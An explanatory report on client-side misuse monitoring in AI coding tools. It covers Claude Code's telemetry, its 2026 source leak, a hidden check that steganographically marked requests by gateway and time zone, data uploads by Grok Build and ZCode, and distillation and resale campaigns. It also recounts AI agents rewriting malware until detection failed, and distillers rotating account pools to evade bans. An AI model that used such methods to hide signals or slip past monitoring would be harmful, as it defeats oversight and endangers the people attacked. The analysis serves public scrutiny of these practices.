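# Monitoring for misuse inside AI coding tools: how far it can legitimately go

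## What an AI coding tool can see and report

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on a user's computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and continues until it finishes the task or the user stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code is a prominent example. The model that does the reasoning runs on a company's servers. The user installs a client, a program that sends text to the model and carries out the actions its replies call for.

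Misuse of AI coding tools here means uses that companies forbid, namely copying the model, reselling access, using the tool from barred regions, and dangerous uses such as cyberattacks. A company can look for misuse in the requests and account data that reach its servers (server-side monitoring). It can also put code into the client that looks for signs of misuse on the user's machine and reports them (client-side monitoring). Client-side monitoring became a public controversy in June 2026, when people discovered that Claude Code had been flagging users with apparent links to China without telling them.

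### From the terminal to the model and back

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder and asks it in one sentence to fix a login bug. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates such a session and gives the size of each piece of text in tokens, the words or fragments of words that models take in. The request is 45 tokens long, but by the time the developer types it, the client has already gathered nearly 8,000 tokens of other material that doesn't appear on the developer's screen. This material includes Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, notes from earlier sessions, the project's written conventions, the names of available tools, the state of the project's version history, and a short description of the surroundings, including the working folder and the operating system and its version.

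All of it goes to the server along with the sentence. The first reply is usually an instruction to open a file. The client opens the file and sends its contents in the next request, and the loop repeats. In the simulated session, the model reads four source files (6,900 tokens in total), searches the code, edits two files and runs the project's tests, whose output also goes to the server. For each file the model reads, the terminal shows a single line with the file's name.

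Ordinary use therefore transmits a good deal of confidential material, even without monitoring. According to *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a paper on recording what coding agents do, the agents' traffic contains private source code, credentials and unreleased features, and developers of recording systems cannot assume they are allowed to forward that traffic to a central collector.

The client can access more than it sends. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the tool can access files in the project folder, files elsewhere if the user permits it, and any command the user could run. Permission rules limit what the model may do with this access. In manual mode, the developer approves file edits and commands. In recent versions, most sessions start in an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

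Those rules apply to the model's actions but not to the client's own code, which runs with the user's rights like any other installed program. Without a permission prompt, the client can read the computer's time zone and language, the account in use, and the environment settings (named values, sometimes including passwords and network addresses, that programs read when they start). Some of this reading is unavoidable, because the client needs the address it sends requests to. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes features that Claude Code turns off when that address is not Anthropic's own, so checking where a user's requests are going can have a purely technical purpose.

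Even a client with no monitoring code sends the server a fair amount of information. Every connection comes from a network address, which gives a rough location, and the user's credential identifies an account. Claude Code adds a session identifier and, where the model has delegated part of the work, an identifier for the subordinate agent. On direct connections, recent versions also send the type of request and how long each tool took to run. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists these labels and states that the newer ones never contain prompt text or file contents.

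Even the way a program makes a request can identify it. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, examined the requests that nine coding agents made to a live documentation site and found recognisable patterns in their headers and in how they fetched pages. The site could record these patterns without access to anyone's computer.

### Four kinds of outgoing data

Traffic leaves a user's machine for four purposes: to perform the task, to report to the company how the software is running (operational telemetry), to fetch configuration that the company sets remotely, and to detect misuse. The table, drawn mostly from Anthropic's *Data usage*, lists the main flows that Anthropic documents for Claude Code on a user's own computer.

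| What leaves the machine | Default | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, file contents and command output needed for the task | Always on | No |
| Usage metrics: speed, reliability, patterns of use | On with Anthropic's own service; generally off through other cloud providers | Yes, with the loss of some features |
| Error reports, to the outside company Sentry | On with Anthropic's own service; off through other cloud providers | Yes |
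| Feedback report, with the full conversation and code | Only when the user sends one | Yes, by disabling the command |
| Rating of a session | On with every provider | Yes |
| Session transcript after a rating | Only if the user answers yes | Yes |
| Request for feature settings | On with Anthropic's own service; generally off through other cloud providers | Yes, with the loss of some features |
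| Name of a website, for a safety check before the agent opens a page | On with every provider | Yes, by a separate setting |
| Version checks and automatic updates | On | Yes |

Users cannot turn off the sending of task data, because the model cannot work without it, but they have some choice over what happens to it afterwards. People with individual accounts decide whether Anthropic may train future models on their sessions. If they agree, it keeps the data for five years, and otherwise for 30 days. Anthropic does not train on business customers' code or prompts unless the customer has chosen to provide them for that purpose. It normally keeps their data for 30 days, though some enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep none. These terms have changed since the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Data usage*, under which the company did not by default train generative models on anything sent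 to Claude Code, and usage metrics went to an outside service called Statsig.

Telemetry is data about use, errors or surroundings that a program sends to its maker. Anthropic states that its usage metrics contain no code or file paths. The transcript that a user may agree to share after rating a session reveals far more, because the client uploads source code unchanged, though it blanks out API keys and access tokens (strings of characters that programs use as credentials) that match known patterns. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that employers can also collect usage, cost and tool activity from Claude Code in their own systems. Programmers call that telemetry too, though an employer sets it up for its own use.

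Remote configuration mainly sends data to the client, but the client has to request it. Claude Code fetches feature flags from Anthropic, which are switches for parts of the program already on the user's disk. Employers can also set policy centrally, and the client checks for changes at startup and every hour. Two people with the same version of the client may be running different features, so an outsider who inspects the code may also need to know how the flags were set. Turning off telemetry also turns off flag fetching, so a user who declines to send metrics loses features including remote control of sessions and, on several plans, the automatic permission mode as a default. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, the employer's usage dashboard also stops receiving data from these developers.

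Anthropic's *Data usage* lists no flow with the stated purpose of detecting misuse in sessions on a user's own machine, but for sessions on Anthropic's virtual machines, it gives abuse prevention as a reason for passing outbound traffic through a proxy. Two documented flows on the user's machine come fairly close to misuse detection. One is the website check, in which the client sends a site's name, without the full address or the page's contents, for comparison with Anthropic's blocklist. The general switch for turning off non-essential traffic does not turn off this check.

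The other is a short attribution block that Claude Code puts at the start of the instructions to the model. It contains the client's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. (Fingerprinting more often means sorting or recognising users by traits of their machine or behaviour.) Anthropic's servers use the block to attribute the traffic, then remove it before the model processes the request. Users can turn the block off for most requests. Anthropic says this setting is for compatibility with gateways and is not a privacy control, because on a direct connection the company receives the full request anyway.

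That reasoning holds for a fingerprint of the conversation, because the server already has the conversation and could compute the fingerprint itself. It would not hold for a signal derived from the computer's time zone or network settings, which the server may have no other way to learn. The attribution block also shows that a signal can travel inside the request that performs the task, so turning off telemetry does not stop it.

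### What a gateway changes

A gateway is a server that receives a user's requests and passes them on to the model. An employer, a routing service or a reseller may run it. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* describes the usual arrangement in a company. Each developer's client sends its requests to the gateway with a credential issued by the gateway. The gateway checks the developer's identity, applies the employer's rules on access and spending, and forwards the request with a different credential, which belongs to the organisation and is the same for every developer.

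The provider's server then receives the gateway's network address instead of the developer's, and the organisation's account instead of the individual's. Requests from a developer in Shanghai and another in Chicago would show the same address and account. Employers have good reasons, unrelated to concealment, for using a gateway. Anthropic's *LLM gateway* mentions keeping the provider's key off developers' machines, tracking usage by team, enforcing budgets, and logging requests for compliance. The provider bills whoever owns the credential that the gateway forwards.

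The concealment is only partial. The text of each request still passes through, along with the operating system and the path of the working folder, which often includes the user's name. Version checks, downloads and the website check bypass the gateway and go straight to Anthropic. By default, usage metrics do too when the gateway leads to Anthropic's service, unless the developer has signed in to Anthropic's own gateway product. If the developer sets the gateway's address but keeps a personal Claude login, the personal account remains in use.

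But the missing information is often what matters most to a company trying to enforce its rules. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but distilling another company's model without permission is disputed. Resale means selling access to people who have no agreement of their own with the company, and a reseller's gateway can mix many customers' requests under one account. A regional restriction is a company's rule barring users or owners in certain countries from its service, whereas an export control is a law limiting the transfer of goods, software or technology to certain countries or persons.

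Enforcing any of these rules depends heavily on knowing who sent a request and from where. The client can supply this information better than the server can, because it runs on the user's machine, before the gateway handles anything, and can read the local time zone and the gateway's address. A company can have the client turn such facts into a signal and send it with the request. There is less reason to do this for cyberattacks and other dangerous uses, because much of the evidence is in what the user asks the model to do, and the server receives that text even when it comes through a gateway.

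The client has the gateway's address, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code cannot identify the provider behind an ordinary gateway. The use of a gateway also doesn't show whether an employer or a reseller runs it. A company that infers misuse from such settings may wrongly flag a legitimate user.

How far a company may go in using the client this way depends only partly on what it collects. It also depends on why the company collects a signal, how users find out, and what happens to the people it flags. A program may read the time zone to print the correct local time, but the company could also use it to guess whether a person is in China. Users might learn of the practice from the documentation or from someone who has reverse-engineered the program. A flag might only be counted in a statistic, or it might lead the company to close an account.

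## What was found in Claude Code, Grok Build and ZCode in 2026

In 2026, outsiders discovered that three coding agents were sending data their users did not know about. Claude Code is the best documented case. Its source code leaked accidentally in March, and a hidden check was discovered in June.

### The March source leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code's client. The company had included a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The file was a source map, which links the compressed program that users install to the code that programmers wrote. It exposed roughly 512,000 lines, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic blamed human error. Anthropic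 withdrew the package, but developers had already copied it widely.

Specialists already knew some of the contents because they had been taking the compressed program apart for months. A security researcher using the pseudonym "Antlers" went through the readable version for The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026). At each launch, the client sent Anthropic identifiers for the user, session, account and organisation, along with the software version, platform, terminal type, a list of enabled features and, if available, the user's email address. When the network was down, it saved this data to disk. Error reports also included the working folder, which can reveal a project's name.

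This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that its usage metrics contain no code or file paths, because error reports are a separate flow. But it means the metrics arrived with a name attached, which users might not guess from a description such as "speed, reliability, patterns of use".

Antlers made a broader claim to The Register: "If it's seen a file on your device, Anthropic has a copy." This fairly describes how the tool works but overstates how long Anthropic keeps the copy, which depends on the customer's retention terms. The client also kept a plain-text record on the user's disk of the files it read, the commands it ran and the edits it made.

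The leak also showed that Anthropic could remotely turn features on or off in the middle of a session, including the analytics, and disable particular versions of the client. For enterprise customers, Anthropic ran a server whose settings overrode other settings on the user's machine, took effect immediately, and could change the address to which the client sent its requests. The client prompted the user about dangerous changes, but Anthropic's code defined which changes counted as dangerous, and The Register found that routine changes appeared to go through without notice.

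One experimental feature, available only to Anthropic's employees, could download instructions from a remote server and carry them out. The Register noted that if Anthropic enabled it for customers, it would in theory be a way to run code on their machines. The source code shows that these capabilities existed, but not whether Anthropic ever used them against a customer's wishes.

Remote control was already an issue in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Defense Department over a ban on the company's services. The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its technology during military operations. Anthropic replied that it had no access to a model once the government had deployed it in a classified environment. The Register found this credible under certain conditions, but concluded that Anthropic had far more access to everyone else's installations.

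Kim (2026), an independent developer who analysed the leaked code on the day of the leak, described one part that dealt with misuse, an anti-distillation feature. When Anthropic switched it on, the client sent the server a request to add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. Anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model would then record these decoys too.

Another feature attached a computed code to each request so that Anthropic's server could check that the request came from the genuine client. Kim compared it to digital copy protection. The feature had a clear commercial purpose. Third-party tools had been using Claude Code's internal interfaces to pay subscription rates instead of per-token charges, and ten days before the leak, Anthropic had used legal threats to make OpenCode, another coding tool, remove a built-in Claude login.

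By the end of March, anyone who had followed the leak knew that Anthropic was using the client to enforce its rules. The two features Kim described protected the service without sorting users by location or possible employer. The decoys were added to the model's instructions, and the computed code authenticated the software.

Most of the discussion was about swearing. The client compared what users typed with a list of profanities and complaints, and appeared to log matches as signs of frustration. Kim told Scientific American that this was "just a product health metric" that let Anthropic see whether frustration rose or fell between releases, and that it did not change the model's replies. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, was more concerned that a company could collect such a signal for one purpose and later use it for another.

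Both can be right, because Kim was describing what the client did with the signal, while Bogen was asking about decisions a company makes after the data arrives, which can't be determined from the client code. Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American and declined to comment to The Register.

### The hidden check

Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, compared successive versions of the client and found that version 2.1.91 contained the check that caused the June controversy, but 2.1.90 did not. Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April, two days after the leak, which is probably why neither Kim nor The Register mentioned the check.

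Two people disclosed the hidden code in Claude Code on 30 June. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with the first disclosure. The other was the web developer Thereallo, who had been inspecting the client for privacy reasons and described the finding in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Thereallo found the code by reading the program and had not observed a marked request being sent, because the check was inactive on the developer's own machine.

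The client ran the check only if the user had set it to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's own, as people do when they use a gateway, so the check was inactive on most machines. It then compared the gateway's address with two built-in lists. One had 147 entries, covering Chinese internet companies, cloud services and AI companies, as well as services that appeared to resell or reroute access to Claude. The other was a short list of keywords associated with Chinese AI developers. The client also checked whether the computer's clock was set to a time zone in mainland China.

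Headlines about Anthropic tracking "Chinese users" were therefore imprecise. The check marked someone in Berlin who used a gateway on the list, but not someone in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic. Its only inputs were the gateway's address and the time zone. It did not detect virtual private networks, which many people use to conceal their location, and Schmalbach found that it did not look up the computer's public network address or inspect its network connections.

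The client already included a sentence giving today's date in the model's instructions, and it used that sentence to report the result. It changed one punctuation mark depending on the gateway's address and the date format depending on the time zone. A computer could easily detect these changes, which a person reading the sentence would almost certainly miss.

Each request could carry at most three bits of information, because there were eight possible states. The client used one of four forms of the punctuation mark, depending on whether the gateway's address matched neither list, only the first, only the second, or both. It also used one of two date formats, depending on whether the time zone was in mainland China. If most requests were in the same state, the average amount of information per request was lower.

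One of the eight states was the ordinary sentence. A developer in Chicago whose employer's gateway matched neither list would send that sentence, as would a developer without a gateway. An engineer in Shanghai using the same gateway would send the ordinary punctuation with the altered date. Schmalbach reproduced the logic on a local machine with five combinations of address and time zone, and it behaved as described.

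The three bits in the date sentence gave Anthropic only the gateway's category, not its address, and could not identify anyone on their own. But in the code that Thereallo published, the client put that sentence in the same block of text as the user's email address, when it had one. Anthropic could therefore have linked the category to a person, or at least to the account that the gateway used.

Turning off telemetry did not stop the marker, because it was part of the instructions. It is less certain whether marked sentences reached Anthropic. Schmalbach did not record live traffic and pointed out that this depended on whether a gateway forwarded the whole prompt. The gateway's operator could also see the marker.

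Anthropic had made the check hard to notice. It scrambled both lists using a method that Schmalbach judged too weak to count as serious encryption but enough to hide the names from a casual text search. The release notes for version 2.1.91 did not mention the check, according to LegitMichel777's post as summarised by The Decoder. Nor was it mentioned in the documentation or in any setting or warning in the client.

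The check remained in the client for about three months, in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which Anthropic released between 2 April and 29 June, according to Quartz (2026). Schmalbach examined 2.1.91, 2.1.92 and 2.1.196, and a GitHub report described in 机器之心's *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026) confirmed the mechanism in 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. It is safe to infer that the versions in between also contained the check, since Anthropic soon confirmed that it had been running the feature since the spring.

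### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the check in a post on X. He called it "an experiment we launched in March" and said it was meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and "we've actually been meaning to take this down for a while". The Decoder quotes him as promising to remove it completely in the next day's release.

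Shihipar's March date is slightly earlier than the first public version, which the researchers' evidence dates to 2 April. Both dates could be correct if Anthropic tried the check internally before releasing it, or if he was counting from the start of the project. It is less clear what he meant by "experiment". Software companies often use the word for a feature they turn on for a sample of users to compare results. The code Thereallo published has no such sampling, so the check seems to have applied to everyone whose client pointed to a gateway.

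The stated purpose fits the code well. A company trying to detect resale and distillation would be expected to list resellers and Chinese AI companies, and Thereallo had guessed the same purpose before Shihipar posted. The explanation for the timing is weaker, because even if the team had been planning for some time to remove the check, the version released the day before the discovery still contained it.

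屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, observed that Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor said why it had kept the mechanism from users. Shihipar's post, as quoted in the press, also doesn't give the number of requests the client marked or describe what Anthropic did with the results.

The Chinese security company Antiy confirmed through its own analysis, published as *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, that the Claude Code client marked requests. It said that Anthropic's use of the markers to block users or give them worse service was an inference, because nobody outside Anthropic could examine its servers. Antiy found no evidence that the mechanism had stolen code and rejected the label "spyware", but called it a "backdoor risk".

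Anthropic's later statements defended its policy more than its method. A spokesperson told *The Washington Post* that distillation by Chinese laboratories posed "a serious threat to national security" (quoted in Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*). Anthropic also pointed out that it had never permitted the use of Claude Code in China, as All About Industries reported in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*. Both statements address whether Anthropic had a reason to look for these users. A user with an authorised account who connected through an employer's gateway could accept that reason and still want to know why the client had been secretly classifying the gateway.

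Anthropic removed the check as quietly as it had introduced it. Agentpedia, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic released version 2.1.197 on 1 July and did not mention the check in the release notes. By 8 July, Alibaba had banned its employees from using Claude Code for work, as Belanger notes, and Reuters had reported a warning from a platform run by China's industry ministry.

### Grok Build and ZCode

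The next two cases involved far more data. In July 2026, it emerged that Grok Build, the coding agent from Elon Musk's xAI, had been uploading whole repositories, meaning all of a project's files and usually a history of the changes to them. The uploads included files that users had marked as not to be read. A setting that users might have expected to prevent the uploads did not do so.

Uploading the whole repository goes well beyond the traffic a coding agent needs, because it also sends files unrelated to the task. Developers often mark a file as off limits because it contains passwords or customer data, so exposing these files may do the most harm.

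ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese company Z.ai, came under scrutiny in September. The main evidence was a 313-megabyte archive of about 42,000 files, to which Z.ai held the key. Version history made up 86.6% of the archive. It can be more sensitive than the current files because it preserves what developers have deleted, which may include a password that someone saved by mistake and removed a year ago.

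Some ZCode uploads are confirmed, while others were only attempted. An attempted upload is good evidence of what the client was built to do, but it doesn't show that Z.ai received the files.

| | Claude Code | Grok Build | ZCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 June 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Data | Up to three bits per request about the gateway and time zone | Whole repositories, including files marked not to be read | An archive of about 42,000 files, mostly version history |
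| Was the client looking for misuse? | Yes, for resale and distillation | No | No |
| User's control | No setting for the check | A setting that did not stop the uploads | Z.ai held the key to the archive |

The ZCode archive comes to about 2.5 billion bits, some 800 million times as much as the three bits that Claude Code's date sentence could carry at most in one request. Only Claude Code's check was misuse monitoring, and it collected the least. But all three clients ran with broad access to the user's files, and a user who learns that one of them has been secretly sending data has little way of knowing, without reverse-engineering the program, whether it sent three bits or the whole repository.

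## The companies' case for monitoring

Anthropic removed the hidden check without publishing a full defence of it. Malwarebytes noted the lack of a detailed account, and the main public explanation is still Shihipar's short post on X about resale and distillation. Most of the rest of the argument comes from Anthropic's reports on misuse and from statements by other AI companies and the US government.

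The argument runs roughly as follows. Competitors copy Claude, and resellers sell access to it, on a very large scale. The copies lack Claude's safeguards, and the resale gets around Anthropic's regional restrictions. The people responsible hide behind gateways, so Anthropic's servers cannot easily identify them. A small signal from the client could identify them with little burden on everyone else, as long as they don't know to look for it.

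The evidence of copying and resale is strong, but there is much less evidence that a secret signal from the client was a good remedy, partly because Anthropic has released no results from it.

### How much copying

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

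According to a news report carried by Euronext, Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a letter of 10 June to two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee.

By September the list had grown to seven laboratories. The table gives the counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), with daily averages calculated from them.

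| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), the maker of ZCode | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |
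| SenseTime and MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added. If both are complete, Alibaba's operators had more than 120 million exchanges after 5 June. Otherwise, Anthropic must have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter. The hidden check was in Claude Code throughout May and June, but Anthropic has not said whether the check helped uncover the campaign.

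The counts also include uses other than collecting training data. Most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning up material it had already extracted. Moonshot was passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and showing those customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't give the proportion.

Other American companies have made similar complaints. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek kept trying to distil its models, and that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Lawfare noted that Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

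The US government then took up the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told federal agencies in April that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused StepFun and five companies that are also on Anthropic's September list of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

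Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The agencies also call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic was more cautious in February. It told Fox News that it could not precisely quantify the laboratories' gains, though it called them "meaningful" and "substantial".

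None of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, denied the allegations and called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development. TechRadar reported that the embassy had responded to earlier accusations by saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

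It is reasonable to accept that large-scale copying happened. Although the silence of the accused is not an admission, several companies have described the same behaviour, and the government has endorsed the accusation in some detail. It is also reasonable to treat the exact numbers as Anthropic's estimates, because the evidence is in its own logs, which outsiders can't check.

### The resale market

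Resale is easier to verify because the sellers advertise. Chinese developers call the services "transfer stations". Customers pay an operator, who forwards their requests to Claude through accounts the operator controls. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab investigated the trade for ChinaTalk in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Sellers have offered Claude on the shopping platform Taobao since 2025, although Anthropic blocks access from China. Qian also pointed to Singapore, which had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, as a sign that some of the demand recorded there comes from China.

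Qian found access to Claude on sale for as little as 10% of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. Qian also found that operators sustained these prices by using stolen credentials, passing off cheaper models as Claude, and selling customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Ars Technica (2026) reported that *The Washington Post* found $100-a-month subscriptions on sale for as little as $12. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

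Resellers can supply data for distillation by saving their users' conversations and selling them. Anthropic reports that SenseTime trained on conversations bought from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' sessions. It also says that MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic therefore has some reason to look for resellers and AI laboratories together, as the hidden check did with its two lists.

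However, most of a reseller's customers may have nothing to do with distillation. In February, Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Those customers may be breaking Anthropic's rules on region and resale, but a freelance programmer who pays $12 for a subscription is not building a rival model, and may also be a victim if the reseller is selling their code.

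### Safeguards, borders and attacks

Anthropic argues that copying is more than a commercial problem, mainly on safety grounds. The company trains Claude to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, and runs further checks around the model. A laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers can acquire Claude's skill without these protections. Anthropic adds in its September report that, in its own research, a model distilled this way could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over.

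Those making this argument differ on how certain the loss of safeguards is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation lets malicious actors copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". Kratsios went further, writing that it allows them to "deliberately strip security protocols", as ASIS International reported. The weaker claim is better supported, because a laboratory can still add its own safeguards after distillation, and the danger depends on whether it does. Kratsios also acknowledged that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

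There is some evidence of dangerous intent or use. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, and gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, found Chinese research describing distilled models already in use, or proposed for use, in surveillance and in military and cyber operations.

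A simpler argument for monitoring is that it helps enforce limits on who may use the models. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It argues that distillation lets foreign laboratories close the gap that US export controls on advanced chips are meant to preserve. According to ASIS International, a House committee found in April that Chinese users and firms had kept their access through proxies and resellers even after American laboratories tightened their controls. This part of the case is well documented, since transfer stations exist to get round the restrictions. It is less clear that any law obliged Anthropic to look for these users. Malwarebytes suggested that a US order of 12 June suspending foreigners' access to some models may have prompted the check, but the check had been in the client since 2 April.

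Companies also want to stop people from using the model itself to do harm. The misuse described in Anthropic's September report includes cyberattacks, biological misuse and work on conventional weapons. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to run much of an operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

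In another case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI credentials and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. On the provider's servers, such requests look like the legitimate customer's. A signal from the client could help, for instance by showing that the credential had moved to an unfamiliar machine. But the check in Claude Code looked only for certain gateways and Chinese time zones, and Anthropic never presented it as a defence against cyberattacks.

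A less dramatic case may support the argument better. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to play most of the people on them, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud, so it mattered who was sending the requests. The operators had got access through Chinese resellers, as in many of the report's cases. But the requests appear to have come from the operators' own servers, in which case monitoring code inside Claude Code would not have detected them.

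### Disagreement among American companies

The companies that complain about distillation also use it. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to fake accounts and to copying without permission.

Other American companies worry that this distinction will get lost. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. Caixin Global reports that the signatories called distillation essential for evaluating and improving models, and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction with targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions. In August, Meta released a model with openly available weights and highlighted that it had been trained using distillation. The signatories don't defend fraudulent accounts in the letter, and the disagreement is mainly over how broad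 the response should be. They also have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and Hugging Face hosts openly available models.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in monitoring, because resellers undercut its prices and distillation produces cheaper competitors. In *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) treated the Alibaba dispute as a question for investors about how well the company could defend its lead. Critics accuse Anthropic of a double standard. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

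The companies' commercial motive is a reason to want outside scrutiny, though it doesn't make their counts false or their safety argument unsound. A lawsuit could have provided that scrutiny, but a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

### Why use the client?

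Even if copying and resale are serious problems, that alone doesn't justify running monitoring code on the user's machine. The companies also need to show that they can't identify the culprits well enough from their own servers.

Gateways make this difficult. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe intermediaries that automatically hide information about the user, and traffic that switches routes when a provider blocks it. Anthropic found Moonshot using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts serving Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

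But Anthropic identified many of the culprits anyway. In its February report, published more than five weeks before the first public version of the hidden check, it attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses, information attached to requests and help from industry partners. It had traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. So gateways slow identification and make it incomplete, but they do not prevent it.

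A client signal could still have helped. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning accounts individually achieves little. If thousands of apparently unrelated accounts sent requests marked with the same category of gateway, the marks could help Anthropic link the accounts.

DeepSeek's conduct is a plausible example. Some people set Claude Code to use DeepSeek's models instead of Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek picked out users of Claude Code and similar tools and secretly relayed some of their requests to Claude. If the user's version of Claude Code contained the check, and DeepSeek forwarded the instructions intact, the request could have reached Anthropic with a mark showing that it had come through a Chinese AI company. Anthropic's servers might have received no other direct evidence of this. However, the marked request would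 have come from a DeepSeek customer who didn't know that Anthropic was receiving it.

The check could have worked this way, but without results from it, its benefit is an assumption. Anthropic's totals also don't show how much of the copying, if any, went through Claude Code.

Later results also raise the question of whether Anthropic needed the check. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning and gives the reduction as "10 to 100 times", the same range. This reduction came after Anthropic had removed the check. Anthropic may not have had equally good alternatives in April, and the figures concern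 distillation, not resale. Still, they fit Shihipar's statement that stronger measures had replaced the check.

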